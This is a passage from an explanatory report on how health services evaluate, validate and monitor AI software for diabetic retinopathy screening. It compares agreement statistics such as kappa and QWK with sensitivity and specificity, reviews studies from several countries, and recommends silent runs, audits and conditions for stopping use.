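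The case for EyeArt is weaker if the service cares mainly about advanced disease. About 97% of the extra cases it found were mild retinopathy with maculopathy. It flagged only about 105 more R2 and R3 cases than MONA, or one for about every 400 extra false alarms. Of 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good vision, each system missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent referral to an ophthalmologist. Most of the others it missed led to repeat imaging at a local clinic. But a service that refers people with maculopathy presumably wants to find it.

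Kappa has an exchange rate of its own, which follows from its formula. For small changes in a system's results, the number of false alarms that kappa treats as equal to one miss is

(1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *c* = (1 − kappa) × (1 − 2 × prevalence).

This rate is about 2 false alarms per missed case at MONA's results, about 3 at EyeArt's and about 5 at NEC's. Kappa ranks MONA above EyeArt because a missed case counts as only two or three false alarms, while EyeArt produces 13 more false alarms for each extra case it finds. Net benefit also weighs missed cases against false alarms, but the service chooses the rate.

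A safety measure can lower kappa for the same reason. Rudnicka and colleagues also tested a rule that sends anyone with reduced vision (6/12 or worse) to a human grader, whatever the software's result. The rule raises MONA's sensitivity from 84.2% to 88.1% and its false positive rate from 13.5% to 26.0%, which works out at about 22 extra readings per extra case. Its kappa falls from 0.53 to 0.36. The rule brings MONA above the English standard for sensitivity, but a programme that judged the change by kappa would reject it.

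### Kappa changes when the disease becomes rarer

Prevalence affects both kappa and the relative weight kappa gives to sensitivity and specificity. The table shows how two-category kappa varies with prevalence for three systems with fixed sensitivity and specificity. One has 90% for both, and the other two are Models A and B from the start of this section.

| Prevalence of referable disease | 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | Model A (70%, 100%) | Model B (98%, 87.5%) |
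|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

As the disease becomes rarer, the first system's false alarms come to outnumber its correct flags, and its kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.28. DAIRET's kappa was only 0.13 for the same reason. Model A raises no false alarms, so its kappa barely changes.

The ranking also changes with prevalence. Model A has the higher kappa at 20% prevalence and Model B at 50%, and the two are equal at about 27%. A developer testing on hospital patients and a screening programme testing on its own population could therefore measure the same sensitivity and specificity for each model but choose different models when they rank them by kappa.

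*High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this kind of result the paradox of Cohen's kappa, and attributes it to outcomes that are very common or to raters who give one answer much more often than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a veterinary example. Two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding and agreed on 53, or 88%. Because nearly all the eyes passed, kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers changed the data so that about half the eyes passed but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

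Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting other figures alongside kappa. The most useful here is agreement calculated separately for each answer. The examiners' agreement was 94% for "fit to breed" but 22% for "unfit", a difference that a single kappa does not show. They also describe an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of prevalence, calculated as twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. This would not help a buyer choose between the London systems, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. NEC's adjusted kappa would be −0.22 and MONA's 0.72.

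Switching to another combined score is unlikely to resolve the conflict either. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, shows that the plain average of the detection rates for each category does not depend on prevalence. With two categories, this is the average of sensitivity and specificity. But this average ranks the eight London systems in exactly the same order as kappa for referable disease. Van Calster and colleagues compared several combined scores across 9,261 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Youden's index, kappa and two similar scores ranked the combinations similarly, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. For a screening service, the disagreement that matters is between sensitivity and any score that combines misses and false alarms using weights the service didn't choose.

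### Several kappas from one EyeArt study

A single study can also produce very different kappas for the same software. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues, 2025) compared EyeArt with an ophthalmologist on 498 people from the Canary Islands screening programme. EyeArt flagged all 189 people the ophthalmologist had diagnosed with retinopathy in at least one eye, and cleared 289 of the other 309, a specificity of 93.5%.

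In the paper's tables, kappa for whether an eye had retinopathy was very high, at 0.923 for right eyes and 0.949 for left eyes. Unweighted kappa for severity grades was lower, at 0.650 and 0.693. The abstract gives kappas of 0.966 and 0.978, but those figures are the percentage agreement on whether an eye had retinopathy.

The lower figures reflect overgrading. The ophthalmologist graded 60 right eyes as moderate or worse, and EyeArt graded 117 that way. Guedes Guedes and colleagues report that EyeArt never graded an eye lower than the ophthalmologist did. If so, their published totals are enough to work out further scores for the right eyes:

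| Score for right eyes | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement on whether retinopathy is present | 96.6% |
| Kappa for whether retinopathy is present | 0.92 |
| Unweighted kappa for severity (four grades) | 0.65 |
| QWK for severity (four grades) | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Kappa for moderate disease or worse | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity and specificity for moderate disease or worse | 100% and 87% |

(The study combined severe and proliferative disease, so there are four grades instead of five. The range for QWK arises because the totals do not fix the exact size of every error.)

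QWK is much higher than unweighted kappa because most of the errors were only one grade. But many of those errors crossed the referral threshold, and about half the right eyes that EyeArt graded as referable were not. The researchers describe this overgrading as a cautious design that avoids missing disease, but they also warn that it could overload eye clinics. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on whether a human grader checks the eyes that EyeArt flags.

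The Canary Islands study's near-perfect agreement on whether retinopathy was present may not hold in other services. The study relied on one ophthalmologist's grades, had very few poor-quality photographs, and included only two people with proliferative disease. In London, a later version of EyeArt had a kappa of 0.57 for the presence of retinopathy.

### When the rankings must agree

If one system has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than another on the same people, it also has the higher two-category kappa at any prevalence, as long as both systems do better than chance. It finds more cases with fewer false alarms, so it ranks higher on every sensible score, however missed cases are weighed against false alarms.

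Three of the London systems had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity than another system. EyeCheckup and DRISTi were worse than EyeArt on both measures, and Retmarker was worse than Remidio. A buyer could drop those three before discussing how bad a miss is, although a service that gives extra weight to proliferative disease might keep Retmarker, which flagged slightly more of it than Remidio (97.7% against 97.1%). These comparisons apply only to the thresholds tested. Six of the eight systems had a second threshold, meant for more severe disease, which gave fewer false alarms and lower sensitivity for referable disease.

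QWK on five grades has no such guarantee. A hypothetical Model C gives grade 2 to all 200 people with referable disease in the opening example and grade 0 to everyone else. Its sensitivity and specificity for referral are both 100%, but its QWK is 0.86, below Model A's 0.965, because it never uses grades 1, 3 or 4.

QWK can even fall when a system improves. Opitz describes a basic expectation that a correct answer should never lower a score and a wrong answer should never raise it. Li and colleagues' network graded 200 severe images as proliferative. Correcting all 200 would lower its QWK from 0.511 to 0.507. The correction would remove 200 points of penalty, but it would also make the network's grades less spread out, which would reduce the penalty expected by chance by about 1,190 points. Sensitivity and specificity for referral would not change.

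To choose between two five-grade systems for a referral service, an evaluator needs to reduce each confusion matrix to "refer" and "don't refer" at the local referral threshold, then compare the missed referrals and false alarms. A higher QWK alone is not a reason to prefer one system.

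## Testing at the site of use and deciding whether to deploy

A health service can't tell from published scores how its preferred system will perform on its own patients. Quadratic weighted kappa, sensitivity and specificity can all fall sharply when the photographs come from a different site, and none of them measures whether people who need a specialist see one. The service therefore has to test the system where it will be used, before and after it goes live.

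### One model on two sets of photographs

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a standard neural network on 2,930 photographs from APTOS, the set used in the 2019 contest. They tested it on 366 other APTOS photographs and then, without adjusting it, on 1,744 from Messidor-2. Referable disease means ICDR grade 2 or worse, without macular disease.

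| | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| QWK (95% interval) | 0.873 (0.831–0.909) | 0.455 (0.400–0.507) |
| Sensitivity | 127 of 137 (92.7%) | 160 of 457 (35.0%) |
| Specificity | 215 of 229 (93.9%) | 1,243 of 1,287 (96.6%) |
| AUC for referable disease | 0.984 | 0.795 |
| Healthy according to the reference grade | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| Healthy according to the model | 53.8% | 86.4% |

On Messidor-2 the model flagged few images. It missed about two thirds of those with referable disease, while its specificity rose slightly. A clinic might have been slow to notice the problem, because more than three quarters of the flagged images did show referable disease and specialists would have had little reason to complain about the referrals. The 297 missed images were among the 1,540 that the model did not flag, which nobody would have looked at again.

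The drop in QWK is too large to be explained by the mix of grades alone, although QWK does depend on that mix. The model correctly graded 83% of moderate images in APTOS but 19% in Messidor-2, and 53% of mild images in APTOS but 1.5% in Messidor-2. Each of these rates is calculated within a single grade, so it does not depend on how many images there are of each grade.

### Separating lost discrimination from shifted thresholds

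A model can fail on new photographs in two ways. Its scores may all be too low, so that diseased eyes still rank above healthy ones but no longer reach the threshold. Or it may rank diseased eyes above healthy ones less reliably. A service can correct the first problem by lowering the threshold, but not the second.

Boumeshed and colleagues used the AUC to tell the two apart, because it does not depend on any threshold. It fell from 0.984 to 0.795, so the model had lost some of its ability to discriminate.

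The thresholds had also shifted. The researchers added up the model's probabilities for grades 2 to 4, and the threshold with the highest Youden's index was 0.187 on APTOS and 0.007 on Messidor-2. The model gave the new photographs very low probabilities of referable disease, although these still gave some indication of which photographs showed it.

To measure how much sensitivity a new threshold could recover, the researchers divided the Messidor-2 images into five parts. They chose the threshold on four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Sensitivity rose from 35.0% to 67.6%, and specificity fell from 96.6% to 77.7%. In this set of images, that means about 149 more cases found and 243 more false alarms. Almost any screening service would accept that ratio of 1.6 false alarms per extra case.

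Applying the same procedure to the cut-points between all five grades raised QWK from 0.455 to 0.583, recovering about a third of what the model had lost. Recalibration also needs reference grades for local photographs, so a service cannot do it from the software's output alone.

The result was still not good enough for screening. The researchers had chosen the new threshold to make the sum of sensitivity and specificity as large as possible, and that sum was about 145%. A human grader in England needs sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80%, which add up to more than 165%. No threshold could have brought this model up to that standard on Messidor-2, so a service with these results should reject the model or ask the developer to retrain it.

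### Training runs and image processing

A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training a neural network. Boumeshed and colleagues trained the model four times, changing only the seed.

| Seed | QWK on APTOS | QWK on Messidor-2 | Sensitivity on Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main model) | 0.873 | 0.455 | 35.0% |
| 456 | 0.878 | 0.420 | 29.1% |
| 123 | 0.883 | 0.437 | 30.9% |
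| 789 | 0.893 | 0.327 | 16.0% |

The four versions had almost the same QWK on APTOS, but their QWK varied about six times as much on Messidor-2. The version with the best APTOS score did worst on Messidor-2, where it missed 84% of referable disease. A developer choosing among the four by APTOS score would have shipped that version, though four runs are too few to show that this is a pattern.

Image processing also affected performance. The researchers normally sharpened the contrast of every photograph before the model graded it. When they skipped this step on Messidor-2, as an earlier version of their pipeline had done, QWK dropped from 0.455 to 0.326 and sensitivity from 35.0% to 21.9%. When they swapped the red and blue colour channels, QWK fell to 0.700 on APTOS and 0.074 on Messidor-2. A clinic could introduce this kind of error by changing how its camera exports files.

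They also ruled out duplicate images as the cause. Thirty-one of the APTOS test images had near-identical copies among the images used for training or for choosing the model, which could have inflated the original score. Removing these and two internal duplicates lowered QWK only to 0.866. Several other possible causes remain, including differences in cameras, patients and reference grading, and the study could not separate their effects.

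A commercial system's score would probably fall less, because this model was small, was trained on few photographs, and used images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The score of a more elaborate model by Sheng and colleagues, which Boumeshed and colleagues cite, fell from 0.896 to 0.642 between the same two datasets. That drop is smaller, but still large enough to make the APTOS score a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

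### MONA in Zagreb and in London

Certified products also perform differently in different places. Tomić, Vrabec and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, tested MONA on 592 eyes of 296 people at a diabetes clinic in Zagreb, Croatia. Sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 100% and specificity was 99.81%, both far above the targets in the American trials. In London, MONA's sensitivity was 84.2% and its specificity was 86.5%.

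Much of the gap in sensitivity comes from the definition of referable disease. The Zagreb figure covers ICDR grade 2 or worse and leaves out the macula. In London, three quarters of referable cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy, and MONA flagged 79.9% of those. Without them, its London sensitivity would have been about 98%, which is compatible with the Zagreb result. (The comparison is rough, because some eyes with ICDR grade 2 count as mild in England.)

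The clinic scored macular disease separately, and MONA found all 13 affected eyes. With so few eyes, the true sensitivity could be well below 100%. The lower end of the study's confidence interval is 75.3%, and a system that detects 79.9% of such eyes would find all of a random 13 about one time in 20.

Case mix explains part of the gap in specificity. Only 17 (3%) of the 528 Zagreb eyes without referable retinopathy had mild disease, compared with 23% of the equivalent visits in London. MONA raised one false alarm in Zagreb, but would have raised about 29 if it had flagged healthy and mildly diseased eyes there at its London rates.

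Several differences could account for the rest:

- The London test counted any sign of retinopathy as a positive result, while the clinic used MONA's threshold for referable disease. This would lower specificity in London, although it should have raised sensitivity there.
- The clinic excluded people with other retinal diseases, mature cataracts or poor cooperation. Its specialists rated every photograph from the standard camera good or excellent. London included routine photographs of all qualities.
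- One experienced nurse took all the pictures in Zagreb. MONA analysed images from a portable camera that its manufacturer had lent to the clinic, after staff had dilated the pupils.
- Two retina specialists provided the reference grades from a single photograph per eye, and they agreed on every eye. London's graders had two photographs per eye, so they could find disease outside the area that the Zagreb photographs covered.

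The two specialists agreed on all 592 eyes, which is unusual given how often the specialists in Krause and colleagues' study disagreed. It may mean the eyes were easy to grade. Tomić and colleagues call their reference standard weak and advise caution about the high scores.

The sample was also small, with only 64 eyes that had referable retinopathy. The published lower limit for sensitivity, 94.4%, was calculated as if these eyes were independent. If they belonged to 32 people with disease in both eyes, and MONA's errors always affected both, the lower limit would be about 89%. MONA flags an eye that scores above 1.371, and the lowest score among the eyes reported as referable was only slightly higher, at 1.391, so a slightly different camera might have caused a miss.

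The paper's positive predictive value of 85.9% for macular disease needs correcting before anyone uses it for planning. MONA flagged 19 eyes and 13 of them had the disease, so the correct value is 68%. The published value would fit a clinic where about 6% of eyes had macular disease, but in this one only 2% did.

### Four systems on the same Tanzanian photographs

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four commercial systems on 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Graders from the English programme set the reference standard. Of the 26 systems the researchers identified, only four met the criteria and had developers who agreed to publication.

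Referable disease was present in 379 people, or 55%. The counts of misses and false alarms below follow from the published percentages.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 379 | False alarms, of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI (Remidio) | 93.7% | 70.3% | 24 | 92 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 31 | 84 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 40 | 72 |
| OphtAI | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61 | 65 |

Three of these manufacturers also took part in the London study. Of the three, OphtAI had the highest sensitivity in London and the lowest in Tanzania, so a buyer in one country cannot rely on a ranking from another. This reversal doesn't prove that the products suit different populations, because software versions, thresholds and the treatment of ungradable photographs may have differed between the studies.

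Poor photographs account for many of the misses. When the researchers left out images that the human graders had called ungradable, sensitivity rose to between 91.2% and 96.6%. Three of the four systems detected all 93 people with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form of the disease, and SELENA+ missed one.

The study was too small to show which system was better, and the best choice also depends on prevalence. Among these patients, switching from OphtAI to Medios AI would find 37 more cases but raise 27 more false alarms. In a service where 10% of people had referable disease, the same sensitivities and specificities would produce about 8 more false alarms for each additional case found.

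Some practical differences don't show up in any accuracy score. Medios AI works offline as standard and SELENA+ can be supplied in an offline version, but the other two manufacturers said only that they could potentially offer one. The systems also work with different cameras. Either difference could rule out a product for a rural clinic with an unreliable internet connection, whatever the product's sensitivity.

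### Whether patients reach the eye clinic

Finding disease prevents blindness only if the person then gets treatment. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues tested this step in a randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2026. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* summarises the results.

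Half of the participants had their photographs read by AI and received the result and face-to-face counselling straight away. For the other half, the standard group, a health worker at a hospital graded the photographs, and staff gave the result and counselling by phone, usually two to four weeks later. Among people with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those who attended went after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

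The trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, defines the main outcome as attendance among people who truly had referable disease. Anyone the software wrongly cleared therefore stays in the calculation and would normally count as not attending. The outcome is more informative than sensitivity because it reflects both the software's misses and patients' failure to attend.

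The software could have found little more than half as many cases and still matched the standard pathway, if attendance among the people it flagged had stayed the same. This doesn't justify using a less sensitive system, since each person missed still goes untreated. But a service that loses four in five of its patients between screening and treatment would gain more from faster results than from a few extra percentage points of sensitivity.

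The trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of a quick result and an in-person conversation. A human grader at the clinic might have had the same effect, if the hospitals had had one. A smaller trial in Rwanda comes closer to isolating the effect of speed. Its researchers used AI to decide who needed referral in both groups, but gave one group the result immediately and the other after three to five days. Attendance was 51.5% in the group with immediate results and 39.6% in the group that waited.

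*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined the Rwandan trial with five other studies that appeared before the Tanzanian trial. People were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral appointment after AI-assisted screening (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The studies varied widely, and three of the six had a serious risk of bias. Some gave reminders or phone calls only to the AI group.

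The gains were largest, around 40 percentage points, where clinics had previously sent everyone with diabetes to an eye doctor and only about a fifth had gone. They were smaller where human graders already read the photographs. England already uses human graders, so its attendance is unlikely to double. If software only filters images for human graders, the people it flags still have to wait for the human result, and the main advantage of the Tanzanian pathway is lost.

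Even in Tanzania, 64% of people with referable disease in the AI group did not reach a specialist within eight weeks. The published results also cover only attendance, not treatment or sight. Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the trial, has nevertheless committed to using AI in screening programmes in several regions. This is reasonable because the existing pathway worked so poorly, but the same evidence would be a weaker case for deployment in a country where most patients already attend referral appointments.

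### The UK evidence review

The UK National Screening Committee's March 2026 evidence review assesses whether software could replace the first human reading, using three of the committee's tests for changing a screening programme.

| Question | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software accurate enough? | Seven studies with 25 comparisons against human graders | Met for some systems |
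| Does it benefit patients and the service? | Four before-and-after studies from Spain and the United States | Not met |
| Is it good value for money? | No UK study since 2020 | Not met |

The last two verdicts were due to a lack of evidence, not to evidence of harm or waste. The reviewers found no study that replaced the first human grader with software, kept the later human graders, and compared the final grades with those of an all-human pathway.

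The reviewers judged that three of the eight London systems (EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC) matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups. The other five, including MONA, did not. The three that passed also raised more false alarms than the other five, except that DRISTi raised more than EyeArt. The reviewers suggest that such systems may be better suited to filtering images before the first human grader sees them.

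Matching human graders is a relative standard, and it can be a low one. The review rates RetCAD's sensitivity at its manufacturer's threshold as similar to or better than that of human grading. In Karlsburg, RetCAD's sensitivity at that threshold was 70.4%, compared with 78.2% for an ophthalmologist reading photographs. A service should therefore also set its own minimum sensitivity.

The review concludes that there is enough evidence for an in-service evaluation, a trial inside the working NHS programme. Only systems with sufficient sensitivity, no sign of age or ethnic bias, and regulatory approval would qualify. The evaluation would assess the whole pathway, including how human graders respond to the software's referrals, workload, costs and the number of people sent for treatment.

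In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It invited comments on the review until 3 August 2026 and said it would consider them before updating its recommendation. It does not appear to have published a new recommendation by early December.

### Starting with a silent run

A local check can begin without risk to patients. In a silent run, the software grades every new patient's photographs, but nobody acts on its answers and normal human grading continues. Macdonald and colleagues call this kind of study prospective and observational, as distinct from an interventional study, in which the software's answers affect care.

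Pooled results from other sites cannot replace local testing. Chen, Chan and Chan (2026), in *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy*, combined 28 studies and found a sensitivity for referable disease of 96.2% for AI and 88.6% for human graders reading images remotely. The two figures come from different studies, so Chen and colleagues do not claim that AI is better. Their table of studies also shows how much local conditions matter. The share of ungradable results with IDx-DR was 0.9% in a small Austrian study and 36.5% in an American one.

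The silent run should use the clinic's ordinary cameras, staff and patients, and the exact software version and settings the clinic intends to buy. In the first days, the service can compare the share of people flagged and the share with ungradable images with the manufacturer's figures. A large difference may only reflect a healthier or sicker population, but this easy check can give early warning of a problem with cameras or files.

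The service needs reference grades to find out whether the model is missing disease, but fairly few are enough to detect a severe drop in sensitivity. In a test on 20 referable images, Boumeshed and colleagues' model would have had a more than 99% chance of flagging at least 15 at its APTOS sensitivity, but a less than 0.1% chance at its Messidor-2 sensitivity.

Telling an adequate system from a slightly inadequate one takes far more people. By the earlier sample size calculation, if the software misses 10 people with referable disease, a service needs 119 such people in total to establish that sensitivity is above 85%. At a prevalence of 10%, the silent run must include about 1,200 people. As in an approval study, a specialist should check the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

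If sensitivity is too low, the service can follow the same steps as Boumeshed and colleagues. It should first check that the photographs reach the software in the form the manufacturer expects. Then it can calculate the local AUC and see whether any threshold gives acceptable sensitivity and specificity. If one does, and the manufacturer and regulator allow the change, the service can adopt that threshold after testing it on new patients. If none does, the service should not deploy the system.

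Nobody sees the software's answers during a silent run, so the run cannot show whether graders would start to rely on them or whether patients would attend sooner. The service can learn this only by using the software in live care, preferably at one or two sites first.

### Results by grade and by group

The service should report results from the silent run by grade, with macular disease separate, and then by patient group. The UK review calls for results by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity. It may also be worth reporting them by type of diabetes, since specificity in Lodi was only 50% among people with type 1.

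Earlier results for a patient group may not hold at a new site. Tomić and colleagues cite an evaluation of MONA in which sensitivity among white patients was 84.0%, but in their own study, where all the patients were white, it was 100%. Differences in disease definitions, cameras and sample sizes could all have contributed.

Comparisons between patient groups are unreliable when the groups are small. If a group contains 30 people with referable disease and the software finds 27, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 73% to 98%. If ten groups are tested and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will appear to differ from the rest by luck. A poor result in one group is therefore a reason to collect more cases from that group before deciding. The service can keep human grading for those patients in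 the meantime.

### Auditing the people the software clears

Once the system is in use as a filter, finding its misses requires an audit in which graders read a random sample of the cases it cleared. The sample should be mixed with flagged cases so that the graders cannot tell which are which.

The size of the audit determines what it can detect. In the invented programme from earlier sections, the software has a sensitivity of 97%, and 0.4% of the people it clears have referable disease. If sensitivity fell to 85%, that share would rise to 2.1%. The table shows how well two audits would detect the change.

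| Cleared cases read | Cases expected at 97% sensitivity | Cases expected at 85% | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 or more | 4% | 43% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 10.6 | 6 or more | 2% | 95% |

A service that reads 10% of cleared cases would have to screen about 7,200 people to read 500 such cases. If it reads half of them, it needs to screen only about 1,450. The UK review therefore suggests temporarily reading a larger share when the software is new, and a small clinic may have to keep the share high for longer.

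The audit also gives a running estimate of sensitivity, provided the service scales up the missed cases it finds to cover everyone the software cleared. For example, suppose the programme screens 10,000 people and graders confirm referable disease in 970 of those flagged. The software clears 6,930, and an audit of 693 finds 3 with referable disease. Because the audit covers a tenth of the cleared cases, those 3 represent about 30 misses. Sensitivity is then 970 of 1,000, or 97%. Without the scaling, it would appear to be 99.7%. The estimate is still rough, because 3 cases in the sample are compatible with about 6 to 88 misses overall, or a sensitivity between 92% and 99%.

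### Software updates and new cameras

A new version of the software is effectively a new system. Among the four training runs in Boumeshed and colleagues' study, a version that scored slightly higher on the developer's own test images was much worse on others, so a manufacturer's assurance is not enough. The UK review recommends continuing to monitor performance because most systems receive regular updates, some of which change the algorithm.

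The service can prepare for this by keeping the photographs and reference grades from the silent run. Before each update, it runs the old and new versions on these photographs and asks a specialist to review every patient whose result has changed. This is much quicker than a new study and more sensitive to small changes, because both versions grade the same patients. The manufacturer should not have access to the stored photographs, because the next version may then have been trained on them.

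The stored set can't reveal problems with equipment bought later. The clinic needs a short new silent run when it gets a new camera, changes how staff compress or crop images, or stops dilating pupils. Contracts should require the manufacturer to give notice of every update and let the service delay it.

### Conditions for stopping

Before the software goes live, the service should write down what would make it suspend use, while nobody has a stake in keeping the system running. The triggers below are examples for the invented programme, not published standards.

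| Signal | Example of a trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Referable disease among audited cases | 6 or more in 500 | Return to full human grading and re-read recent cleared cases |
| Proliferative disease in a cleared person | One confirmed case | Recall the person urgently, look for the cause and search for similar cases |
| Share of people flagged or ungradable | A change of more than a quarter from the silent run for two weeks | Check the cameras, image files and software version |
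| Software version | Any change that the service has not tested | Restore the old version or return to human grading |
| Wait for an urgent eye appointment | Longer than the service's own limit | Add human checks before referral, and review the threshold |

One missed case of proliferative disease should prompt an investigation but not automatically end the programme. Every system in the London study missed some, and so did the human graders. The investigation should establish whether the miss was isolated or came from something that affects many patients, such as a faulty camera.

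A service can suspend the software only if someone else can do the grading. In the invented programme, the filter cuts the graders' workload by 69%. If the service lets most of its graders go, it will be unable to suspend the software safely when an audit finds a problem. It should keep enough trained graders, or a contract with another programme, to read everyone's photographs for as long as a repair is likely to take, and include that cost when it calculates what the software saves.
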